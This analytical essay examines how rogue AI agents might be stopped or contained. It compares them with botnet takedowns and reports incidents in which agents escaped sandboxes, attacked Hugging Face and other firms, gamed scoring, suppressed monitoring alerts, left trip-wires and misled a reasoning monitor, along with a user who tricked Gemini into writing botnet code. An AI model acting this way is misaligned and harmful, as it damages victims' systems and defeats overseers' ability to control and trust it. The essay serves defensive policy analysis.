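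He wrote 11% of the text in the logs, which TrendAI reports as his share of the work. This probably understates his importance, because choosing a victim takes fewer words than writing a server. TrendAI also estimates that the AI did all the coding, 90% of the troubleshooting and 80% of the design.

An arrest would still have stopped him. The infected computers would have kept contacting the server every five seconds, but nobody would have left commands there, and he seems to have had no partner who could take over. In that respect he was easier to stop than the GozNym ring, whose members did different jobs in several countries.

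But arresting Bandcampro would have removed less labour from the criminal market than arresting GozNym's developer, who had years of experience and could have worked for other gangs. Bandcampro's experience mattered much less, because the instructions for running his botnet fit into three text files that print on four pages. Anyone who gets those files and can persuade an AI to follow them can start where he left off. TrendAI expects such files to spread through forums and warns that server takedowns, though still effective, matter less when an attacker can rebuild in minutes. Each arrest may therefore end a whole operation, but police may have many more operations to deal with.

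The company that provides the AI can also act against people who misuse it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how the company disrupted malicious users of its Claude models over eight months and passed intelligence to the authorities where appropriate. Cutting off a user is more like seizing a server than making an arrest, because the person can open another account or switch to another company's AI.

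A provider can also train its model to refuse. Bandcampro had tricked Gemini into treating him as an authorised security tester, but when he asked for a self-spreading "agent-bomb" that would infect as many machines as possible, it refused, even for a test. According to the logs, when he could not get round a refusal, he gave up and moved on. The developer's safeguard may therefore have prevented the one step that could have taken this botnet out of his control. It was not reliable, though, because on other occasions the AI refused a request and then suggested how he could do the job by hand.

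### The break-in at Hugging Face

Bandcampro told his AI what to attack, but in July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without being told to. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws, using a set of exercises called ExploitGym. It had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full ability, and ran the agents in a "sandbox", an environment meant to keep them off the internet.

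OpenAI also meant to keep the agents apart, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them left one another messages on an internal server that supplied software packages, and that about 700 joined the attack. Many were working on exercises with no solution and were looking for ways to fool the automatic scoring. They seem to have broken into Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scoring worked.

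No person was directing these agents, but OpenAI owned them, ran them on its own systems, and could have stopped them at any time. Its technical report describes several earlier chances to do so. In late May, an internal team noticed agents using the message board and reaching the internet. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test but advised that the test did not need to stop.

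On July 5, after the agents had overloaded the package server, OpenAI took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt the server, which also wiped the message board. Testing resumed on July 7, and by the next day the agents had found a new way to leave messages and another route to the internet. This resembled a takedown that seizes a server but leaves the operator free. The model mainly responsible had also gone through training while the first message board existed, so it may have learned to look for one.

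Between July 11 and 13, the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers by using flaws in the company's software and login credentials that people had left exposed online. According to KQED, Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down without help, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own tests. METR also concluded that the agents lost access on July 13.

The attack had already weakened by then. Around the start of July 12, a large share of the agents' runs ended at the same time, including those of every central coordinator METR had identified. METR doesn't know why. If the runs had reached a limit, the agents lost their coordinators without anyone deciding to stop them.

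The remaining agents then worked their way into OpenAI's own network. On July 19 a security alert prompted an investigation, and OpenAI began stopping the test runs. The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials that OpenAI had found. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them, which made OpenAI realise that both companies were dealing with the same incident. Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) cites a Reuters report that someone had alerted the FBI well before OpenAI noticed.

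OpenAI began containing the agents about a day after the July 19 alert. But that alert came 22 days after its staff had decided to let an earlier test continue. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered a faster response.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the company quarantined the weights of the model that drove the attack. This is the closest any of these cases came to taking an AI into custody. If nobody else has a copy of the weights, quarantining them works better than jailing one member of a gang, because it stops every agent built on that model at once.

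### Anthropic's four incidents

Nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. In August the company discovered a fourth incident, from January. All four happened during security tests built by the same outside partner. The prompts told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected.

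In each run, a single model worked alone for 10 to 34 hours. In its later assessment of the incidents, Anthropic says it found the first three by searching about 141,000 transcripts. After the fourth incident, it widened the search to 481 million and found no other case as serious. Anthropic could have ended any of these runs, but nobody there knew there was a reason to.

The company is most worried about the case of Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. The model needed a phone number to register an email address, and it tried to pay for one with credentials for online payment services and any cryptocurrency it could find. When that failed, it found a free email provider. Fifteen systems then installed the package, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database.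 The lack of money delayed the model but did not stop it, which fits the view that restricting payments does little to constrain an agent that can find free substitutes.

One internal research model abandoned its attack when it recognised that its target was real. But when Anthropic reran the model from points in the same transcript, it usually continued, so the victim may have been lucky. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. Giving models a reliable way to quit might therefore prevent some incidents even if no human noticed the danger.

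There have been other cases. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions an incident at AISI in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet after testers had deliberately given it access.

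| Case | Who could have stopped it | What ended it | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot Bait | The user, Google, the hosting company | Not reported | The logs cover a month |
| Attack on Hugging Face | OpenAI, Hugging Face | Hugging Face cut off access after many runs had ended | About two and a half days |
| Attack on OpenAI's own network | OpenAI | OpenAI stopped the test runs | About six days before the alert |
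| Anthropic's four incidents | Anthropic, the testing partner | One model stood down; Anthropic found all four incidents afterwards | 10 to 34 hours a run |

In every row, somebody had the power to stop the AI but did not know it was attacking anyone or, at OpenAI in June, did not understand how serious the activity was. By contrast, police hunting a botnet operator usually know about the crime long before they can reach the person responsible.

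### Stopping a job within 35 seconds

OpenAI has since built a faster way to stop its own agents. *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the models running on the company's research computers and can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If the system itself fails, it is designed to stop the models' output rather than let them continue unsupervised.

No police force could arrest a botnet operator in 35 seconds. But the 35 seconds start when somebody decides to stop the job, and in July the delay came before that decision. If Control Room had existed on June 27, staff who saw no need to stop the test would have had no reason to use it.

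Faster detection is the harder part, and the agents may interfere with it. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports the state's claim in its lawsuit that OpenAI had found that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. Anthropic tested new monitors on its own incidents and found that one kind, which reads a model's written reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because the model had kept writing that its surroundings were simulated and the monitor treated this as true. Another kind, which blocks actions as they happen, reliably caught such behaviour.

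Halting a model also leaves in place whatever it has already installed. METR found that some OpenAI agents had set up automatic "trip-wires" to send information to the message board after their runs had ended. Halting Mythos 5 would not have removed its package from PyPI or from the 15 systems that had installed it. Somebody has to remove what an agent has installed, as somebody had to clean the computers that DNSChanger's operators infected before their arrest.

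Control Room covers only OpenAI's research infrastructure. In July, the attacking agents also used computing power outside it, on a cloud machine they had hacked, which another company's customer had rented. The models were still running at OpenAI, so stopping them there would have been enough. It would not have been enough if an agent had copied its weights to the rented machine, the step that the replication experiments tested.

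### Why a lawsuit is not an arrest

On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The state says the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in an environment with known weaknesses and too little oversight. It wants a court to declare OpenAI's conduct a public nuisance, impose civil penalties, and order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards.

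The two sides also disagree about what OpenAI knew. California says that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack days later. OpenAI's technical report says that the company's own alert came first and that the conversation with Hugging Face revealed the connection. In both accounts, Hugging Face knew about the break-in before OpenAI, whose models had carried it out.

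Four days before California sued, a group of nonprofits filed Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Its examples include an agent that entered an Australian government health database and another that sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. Prosecutors have also begun to look at individuals. Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) names the chief executive as well as the company, but it announces a subpoena and no charges.

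An arrest restrains a person immediately, but California filed its suit four months after the attack, long after the agents had stopped, and a judgment may take years. Even arresting OpenAI's executives in July would not have stopped the agents, because the agents did not depend on the executives for instructions. Staff with access to the computers would still have had to shut the agents down.

Civil courts can act quickly when they have something to seize. Microsoft's suit against the unknown operators of the Rustock botnet led to a surprise seizure of their servers, and in the Coreflood case the court let the FBI replace the botnet's control servers. A judge could also order a developer to switch off a model on its own machines, but the order would not work once copies were running on machines the developer doesn't control.

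A lawsuit can make companies more careful before the next release or test. Companies should be easier to deter than most criminals. OpenAI has an address, a great deal of money and, according to Insurance Journal, plans to sell shares to the public, whereas many booter operators thought the police would never bother with them.

A company that cares only about money will pay for a safeguard when it costs less than the liability it is likely to avoid. Suppose that better isolation costs $10 million a year and cuts the annual chance of a serious escape from 5% to 1%, and that an escape would cost the company $400 million in damages. The expected saving is

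(0.05 − 0.01) × $400 million = $16 million a year

so the isolation is worth buying. Now suppose that investigators can trace only a third of escapes to the company responsible. The expected saving falls to about $5.3 million, and the company would do better financially to take the risk. These numbers are invented, but the problem is real. Liability loses force when an attack is hard to trace, or when the damage is larger than the company could ever pay.

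It is too early to measure whether liability has changed what developers do. In August, almost three months before California sued, OpenAI said it would slow the development of its models while it overhauled its research and training systems. The suit can't have caused that decision, but fear of being sued may have contributed, as may embarrassment or the discovery that the agents had entered OpenAI's own network.

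Rules that require companies to report near misses to the authorities could help, but they may not cover the most relevant models. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that Europe's rules may not apply to the internal model that carried out most of the breach, which OpenAI never intended to release.

Liability for deployers works much the same way, except that a deployer may have less money and understand the model less. Anthropic's incidents show that responsibility can also be divided. An outside partner built the tests with the faulty connection, but Anthropic ran its models in them without the usual safeguards. A court could hold either or both responsible, and each has a reason to leave the checking to the other unless their contract assigns it. Anthropic has since set security requirements that partners must meet before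 they run unreleased models without safeguards.

### When the person within reach cannot stop the agent

Suing or prosecuting someone stops a running agent only if that person can still switch it off. The developer of an open-weight model is the most obvious example of someone who can't, because it has no control over other people's copies. OpenAI was able to quarantine its model in July because it had never released it, but it warned that other companies' models, including open-source ones, would soon be about as capable.

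With an open-weight model, police would have to look for the person running it, as they would with ordinary malware. If Patriot Bait had used an open-weight model, bandcampro would still have been running the operation, and arresting him would still have ended it. But Google could not have intervened, and he might have got the self-spreading program he wanted, which could have kept spreading after his arrest.

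Developers could be held liable simply for publishing a model's weights. This might make them test the model more thoroughly before release, or decide against releasing it. It would do nothing about copies already downloaded, and it would burden the many people who use open-weight models for harmless work.

Stolen weights create a similar problem, except that the developer never chose to release them. The company can quarantine its own copies and may be liable for poor security, but the thief's copies continue to run. The thief could be an outsider or, in principle, the model itself. In July the agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters and reached secret credentials for its cloud systems. OpenAI has said that it is tightening access to its weights.

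A deployer may also lose access to an agent it started. Krueger describes how Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, watched an agent delete her emails in bulk while it ignored her instructions to stop. She had to shut it down, which she could do because she still had access to whatever it was running on. Someone whose agent had changed the passwords on a rented server would have to ask the hosting company to switch the server off.

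The hosting company is better placed than the customer to stop an agent, because it controls the hardware and can usually act without knowing what the agent is doing. But it has to learn which machine to stop, and the customer may be another victim, like the one whose cloud machine the agents hacked in July.

Finally, the people who can stop an agent may be in a country whose government won't make them. American prosecutors have charged Evgeniy Bogachev and Dmitry Khoroshev but have not been able to arrest them, and a subpoena or an injunction would be just as ineffective against an AI developer or hosting company with the same protection. The government might even be running the agent.

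A government that tolerates ransomware gangs may be less willing to tolerate an agent that nobody controls. A gang can stay on good terms with its own government by choosing foreign victims, but an agent that attacks any weak machine it finds would probably also hit the country that shelters it. That government would then have its own reason to order the machines running the agent shut down, although it might wait until the damage at home was serious.

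## The case that containment can work with no one to arrest

Even if nobody can switch off an AI agent, defenders may be able to contain it with tools they already use against ordinary malware. Several large outbreaks ended, or at least became much less dangerous, while their authors were free. In 2009 a coalition of companies cut the Conficker worm's unidentified author off from most of the machines it had infected. In 2017 a researcher stopped the original WannaCry worm within hours by registering a domain name. Police later removed the PlugX worm from thousands of computers after its operators had given up the server that controlled it.

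Like an autonomous agent, these worms could spread without anyone directing them. But they could not change their own behaviour, which gave defenders an advantage they might not have against an agent.

### The coalition against Conficker

On October 23, 2008, Microsoft released a patch for a flaw that let attackers run their own code on Windows computers over a network. Conficker appeared four weeks later and used that flaw to copy itself between computers. About 30% of Windows computers still lacked the patch in January 2009, according to The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study for the US Department of Homeland Security. By then a second version also spread by guessing weak passwords and copying itself onto USB sticks, which the patch did not prevent.

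Infected machines checked 250 domain names a day for instructions. Researchers worked out the formula that generated the names, and a company called Support Intelligence began registering them at its own expense. The same tactic had recently failed against Srizbi, a spam botnet. The security company FireEye kept Srizbi's operators out for about two weeks, but it lacked the money to continue and they regained control.

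The effort against Conficker became sustainable after a February 2009 meeting in Atlanta, described in *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010). ICANN, the body that coordinates the internet's domain names, waived its fees. The companies that run .com, .org and several other domains agreed to block the worm's domain names before its author could register them, and China's registry joined them. When the coalition announced itself on February 12, it had registered every name the worm would generate over the next ten days.

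The author soon released a version that would generate 50,000 domain names a day from April 1, across more than 100 top-level domains. The coalition had less than three weeks to persuade registries around the world to help. Most agreed, but some would not act without a court order. Piscitello warns that even one day's delay could weaken the response, because the list changed daily.

A missed name mattered more for the older versions. Each machine running them tried all 250 names every day, so one missed name could give the author access to any that were online. Machines running the new version tried only 500 of its 50,000 names. If each machine chose at random, one missed name would reach about 1% of them a day. In March the author upgraded nearly a million machines to the new version, partly because the coalition had missed two or three of the older names.

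On April 1 the coalition blocked every domain name, and nothing happened. A week later the author used a peer-to-peer channel, which domain blocking could not close, to install a spam program and fake antivirus software on the upgraded machines. The Rendon Group knew of no later update.

Conficker passes the twelve-month test if the year starts after that update. But the peer-to-peer channel was still there, so blocking domain names can't fully explain why the author stopped. Some researchers wondered whether the publicity had scared the author off, and Microsoft had offered $250,000 for information leading to an arrest. If fear did play a part, the best-known success without an arrest still depended on the attacker being a person who could be scared.

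### Six years of cleaning up

The coalition had mostly cut the author off from the machines, but the machines were still infected. In May 2009 Conficker was infecting an estimated 50,000 computers a day, some of them for a second time, and about seven million computers were infected that October. Members of the coalition told The Rendon Group that cleaning the infected computers had been an "absolute failure" or had barely begun.

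*Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) measured how long the clean-up took, using records of infected machines that contacted the sinkhole from 62 countries between February 2009 and September 2014. It counted internet addresses by the hour to limit double counting, then divided the counts by the number of broadband subscribers to compare countries of different sizes.

Infections typically peaked around the end of 2010, apparently because the worm had run out of vulnerable machines. After that, the number fell by a roughly constant percentage:

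infected machines = H × e^(−γt)

H is the number at the peak, t is the number of weeks since then, and γ is the decay rate. The median γ across the countries was 0.009, so in one year the number fell by

1 − e^(−0.009 × 52) ≈ 37%

Infections fell by about 23% a year in the slowest countries and by more than 50% in the fastest. At the median rate, halving the number of infections takes almost a year and a half, and eliminating 90% of them takes nearly five years. Nearly a million machines were still infected six years after defenders sinkholed the botnet.

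Several countries, including Germany, Japan and Australia, had set up national centres to speed up the cleanup. The centres typically collected data on infected machines, passed it to internet providers and helped the owners remove the malware. Asghari and colleagues found no visible effect on how fast infections declined. If the centres made no difference, there would still be about a 54% chance of seeing a gap at least as large as the one they found between countries with and without centres. Only a handful of countries had centres, so the comparison could have missed a small benefit.

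Internet providers may also have ignored Conficker because it no longer seemed dangerous, but the infected machines were still open to other attackers. Over six weeks in late 2014, 15% of the addresses infected with GameOver Zeus also appeared in the Conficker data, though the overlap was only 6% when the researchers compared the records day by day. Two North American providers that did warn customers said some ignored repeated notices and others caught the worm again soon after removing it.

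A country's level of technological development and its rate of software piracy seem to have affected peak infections more than the centres did. Together, these two factors explained 78% of the differences in peak infections, after allowing for how many people used vulnerable versions of Windows. People with pirated copies often turn off automatic updates. In many countries the number of infected machines fell more slowly than the market share of Windows XP and Vista, so waiting for people to replace old computers might have worked about as well as the clean-up campaigns.

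Police in several countries arrested people linked to the fake antivirus business in 2011, but infections had already started to fall, so the arrests can't have started the decline. Conficker is good evidence that defenders can cut an operator off from most of a botnet without catching anyone. But an autonomous agent would not need orders from an operator, so defenders would have to rely mainly on removing it from machines, which was the part of the Conficker campaign that went badly.

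### The WannaCry kill switch

WannaCry was ransomware that spread by itself through another flaw in Windows. On May 12, 2017, it hit more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017). It affected at least 80 of the 236 trusts that run England's public health services.

Marcus Hutchins, a British researcher, accidentally stopped the worm, as he explains in MalwareTech's *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017). That afternoon he ran a sample of it, saw it contact an unregistered domain name and registered the name. This was routine for him, because his job was to track botnets and he had registered several thousand such names over the previous year. His team briefly feared that the registration had caused the worm to encrypt everyone's files.

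Registering the domain had disabled WannaCry. The malware tried to connect to the domain before doing anything else, and shut itself down if the connection worked. Hutchins believes that its creators wanted to detect researchers' test systems, some of which answer every request, even for domains that don't exist. Once the name was registered, every copy that could reach it shut down, as it would have in such a test system.

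Hutchins warned that the attackers could remove the check and try again. Sophos' *WannaCry Aftershock* later counted more than 12,000 variants in circulation, and all 2,725 that the company analysed could bypass the kill switch. Many of the later variants could spread but no longer encrypt files, which apparently limited the damage. Sophos saw the original version, whose encryption worked, only 40 times. Registering the domain had given people time to install patches, including one that Microsoft released for versions of Windows it no longer supported.

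### Deleting PlugX by command

PlugX is spying software that several hacking groups have used for more than 15 years. A 2020 version copied itself onto USB sticks and spread around the world. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware*, the Chinese government paid a group called Mustang Panda to develop the version that police later removed.

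In September 2023, Aimé and Meslay, researchers at the French security company Sekoia, acquired the PlugX worm's unused control address for $7 (*Unplugging PlugX*, 2024). Between 90,000 and 100,000 internet addresses contacted it every day, and more than 2.5 million did so over six months.

The worm accepted commands without checking who sent them, and one of its built-in commands made it delete itself. A single reply from Sekoia's server could therefore clean any infected computer that contacted it, but an infected USB stick could later reinfect the computer. Sekoia also designed a program that would clean any USB stick plugged in at the time, but it would have had to rearrange the owner's files. The campaign mainly used the self-delete command.

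Getting permission took much more effort than writing the command. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal* reports that 34 countries asked for records of their infections and 22 were interested in removing the malware, but only ten went ahead. French police and prosecutors supervised the work, and Europol passed the method to other countries, according to Security Affairs. In the United States, the FBI obtained nine warrants between August 2024 and January 2025 and used them to delete PlugX from about 4,258 computers and networks without needing each owner's consent.

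Across the ten countries, Sekoia's server sent 59,475 deletion commands to 5,539 addresses, nearly 11 per address. Some addresses may have served several computers, and some computers may have caught the worm again from a USB stick. The campaign reached only a small part of the botnet, and Aimé and Meslay called the worm's way of spreading "nearly unstoppable". Still, as with Emotet's uninstall, police could remove malware from other people's machines without having anyone in custody.

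### What these worms could not do

Conficker accepted new code only if it carried the author's cryptographic signature, so a machine that lost contact with the author kept repeating its last instructions. WannaCry always checked the same domain. PlugX was still contacting the same address three years after its authors built it. Each worm's behaviour stayed the same long enough for defenders to study it.

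The malware changed only when people changed it. Conficker's author responded to the coalition by using many more domain names and adding the peer-to-peer channel. Other people altered WannaCry to get around the kill switch. An AI agent might make such changes itself, as the worm in Guan and colleagues' experiment did when it looked up newly published flaws.

A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose each infected machine reaches two others a week. Some share of the machines it reaches have a weakness that the worm can exploit, and each week defenders clean some fraction of the infected machines. As long as infected machines are only a small part of the internet, the weekly change is

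infected machines × (2 × vulnerable share − removal rate)

If 10% of machines are vulnerable, each infected machine produces 0.2 new infections a week. If defenders remove 10% of infections a week, the number of infected machines grows by 10% a week. The outbreak shrinks if the vulnerable share falls below 5%, or if defenders remove more than 20% of infections a week.

The table starts with 10,000 infected machines. In the second column, the worm has a fixed set of attacks, and patching reduces the share of machines that are vulnerable by 5% of its current level each week. In the other two columns, an agent finds new weaknesses as fast as defenders patch the old ones, so the share stays at 10%.

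| Week | Fixed worm, 10% removed weekly | Adaptive agent, 10% removed weekly | Adaptive agent, 25% removed weekly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 14 | 18,800 | 38,000 | 4,900 |
| 26 | 13,800 | 119,000 | 2,600 |
| 52 | 2,100 | 1,420,000 | 690 |

The fixed worm peaks after 14 weeks and has almost disappeared after two years, even though defenders never work any faster. The adaptive agent keeps growing until it starts to run out of machines. Defenders can still defeat it by cleaning up quickly enough, without having to find every weakness first.

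The numbers in this example are invented, and they probably make containment look easier than it would be. A patch existed before Conficker did, yet the worm took about two years to peak. The number of infected machines then fell by only about 0.9% a week, after allowing for new infections, while the agent in this example would require a removal rate above 20%. Some researchers expect real agents to double within days, which would require much faster removal. Delay also makes containment harder, because an agent that grows by 10% a week doubles in just over seven weeks.

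### Denying an agent computing power

Proposals for containing an AI agent are meant to reduce the number of machines it can use, help defenders remove it faster, or both. They differ greatly in cost and in who would have to agree to them.

| Proposal | Main cost | Legal authority | Cooperation between states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denying computing power | Checks on chip buyers and cloud customers | Export controls and hosting contracts | Countries that make chips or host data centres |
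| Patching at scale | Engineering, and updates that sometimes break things | Mostly software licences | Little, but many manufacturers must take part |
| Defensive AI on one's own network | A large and permanent supply of computing | The network owner's consent | None, although sharing discoveries helps |
| Tool AI that pursues the agent | Damage to bystanders' machines, and another AI to control | Warrants or emergency powers in each country | Every country it enters, unless one acts alone |
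| Internet shutdown | Lost payments, communications and remote repairs | Emergency powers, where they exist | Network operators almost everywhere |
| Electromagnetic pulse | Damage to power grids and electronics | None that clearly covers it | Other nuclear powers must not mistake it for an attack |

Governments could require manufacturers to record where high-end AI chips go, or to build chips that can report their location. Cloud companies could check customers before renting them large amounts of computing power. These measures would make it harder for a criminal to start an agent and for an agent to rent its own machines.

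In the model, denying chips to the agent works much like patching. Suppose 10% of machines are vulnerable but only a tenth of those can run the agent. Each copy then produces 2 × 0.01 = 0.02 new copies a week, so a removal rate of 10% is more than enough to contain it. If smaller models can run on household devices, most of that protection disappears.

A chip's location also doesn't show what it is running. A stolen chip may sit in a data centre whose owner passed every check, so the owner would have to notice the theft. OpenAI's halt system would not help there, because it covers only the company's own research computers.

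Measures to protect a model's weights are most useful before an agent escapes. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) recommends them, along with better safety practices at AI developers. Protecting the weights would reduce the number of people able to release a dangerous agent, but it could not recall copies already running elsewhere.

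### Patching at scale and defensive AI

Asghari and colleagues concluded that automatic updates and clean-ups requiring no action from the owner are among the strongest tools against botnets. They recommended installing security updates by default, even on unlicensed copies of Windows. This is probably the cheapest proposal. It is probably also the easiest to justify, because it would protect people from ordinary criminals even if no AI agent ever escaped.

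But updates have to reach the machine before the attacker does. Conficker turned off Windows updates on the computers it infected, and many cheap devices never receive any. A patch can also show attackers where the flaw is. Conficker appeared only weeks after Microsoft's patch, and an AI agent might need much less time. A software update also doesn't fix a weak password unless it forces the owner to choose a new one.

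Defenders could also use AI to find the flaws first. Companies and governments could probably give a defensive AI far more computing power than an agent could steal, and the defensive AI could examine source code that the attacker has never seen. Suppose a widely used program has 100 exploitable flaws, and each side's chance of being first to any one of them is proportional to its computing power. If the defenders have 20 times as much as the attacker, the attacker would still be first to about

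100 / (20 + 1) ≈ 5 flaws

and one may be enough to break in. The defenders would need 99 times as much computing power to reduce the expected number to one. The calculation may be too pessimistic, because both sides would tend to find the easiest flaws first, which favours the faster side. It is too optimistic in assuming that the defenders' fixes are installed as soon as they are written.

Extra computing power could also raise the removal rate. A defensive AI could watch a company's network around the clock and isolate a suspicious machine within seconds, and the company would need no outside permission. For removals from other people's machines, the PlugX campaign suggests that the delays would come from courts and governments, which more computing power would not speed up.

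*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* gives a broader reason to invest in such defences. If they could stop a hostile superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, they would also stop a criminal or government that used one deliberately. Measures that keep a single company's AI under control don't offer that protection. Stopping a superintelligence is a very demanding standard, but defences that fall well short of it could still contain the much less capable agents in recent experiments.

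### RAND's three emergency options

Vermeer (2025) considers what a government could do if these defences failed and a rogue AI that had spread around the world posed an imminent, catastrophic threat. The paper, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, published by the research organisation RAND, is a preliminary analysis of three extreme measures that one country could, in principle, take quickly and alone: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a global internet shutdown and a specialised "tool AI" sent to fight the rogue one.

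The most destructive option is an electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion high above the earth. The United States produced one in 1962 when it exploded a hydrogen bomb about 250 miles above the Pacific. A pulse could damage the power grid and electronics over a large area, including hospitals and the equipment defenders would need for repairs. It would not reach copies of the AI on the other side of the world, so a government would need several explosions, some of them above other countries. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibits nuclear explosions in space, and another nuclear power might take the explosion for the start of a war.

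An internet shutdown would do less permanent damage, but it would be hard to carry out. The internet has many cables and backup routes, and thousands of separate organisations run its networks. The Conficker coalition needed weeks to get registries in about 100 countries to block a list of domain names, even though the blocking was only a small burden on them. Asking network operators to disconnect their own customers would be asking far more, and any country that refused could leave the agent somewhere to run.

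A shutdown would also leave existing infections in place. In the model, new infections would fall to zero, but cleaning 90% of the infected machines would take 22 weeks at a removal rate of 10% a week. Removal might well be slower, because police could not send deletion commands over a network that was down and technicians would have to visit the machines. Disconnection is also not always safe, since computers infected with WannaCry encrypted their files if they could not reach Hutchins's domain.

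Short, local shutdowns seem more practical. A company that disconnects its data centre for a day can stop an agent from leaving while staff search the machines. It can do this on its own authority and without foreign help, but it has to know the agent is there.

The tool AI would probably do the least collateral damage. *How to kill a rogue AI* describes one version called "digital vermin", programs that modify themselves and colonise networks. They might starve the rogue AI of computing power without anyone having to find every copy. They would also slow down or break the computers of people who had nothing to do with the attack.

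Foreign governments would have good reason to object to such programs on their networks, especially if they suspected the country that sent them of having built the rogue AI. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a RAND exercise in which participants played senior American officials during a global cyberattack by AI agents. The participants' judgement of who was behind the attack shaped the international response. Investigators would therefore still need to trace an agent's origin, even if they did not expect to arrest anyone.

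A government that released a tool AI would also need a way to stop it. Its designers could include a self-delete command, as PlugX had, and have the program accept the command only if it was cryptographically signed, as Conficker did with its updates. But a program that can rewrite its own code might remove the command or stop checking for it, and the government would then have a second agent to contain.
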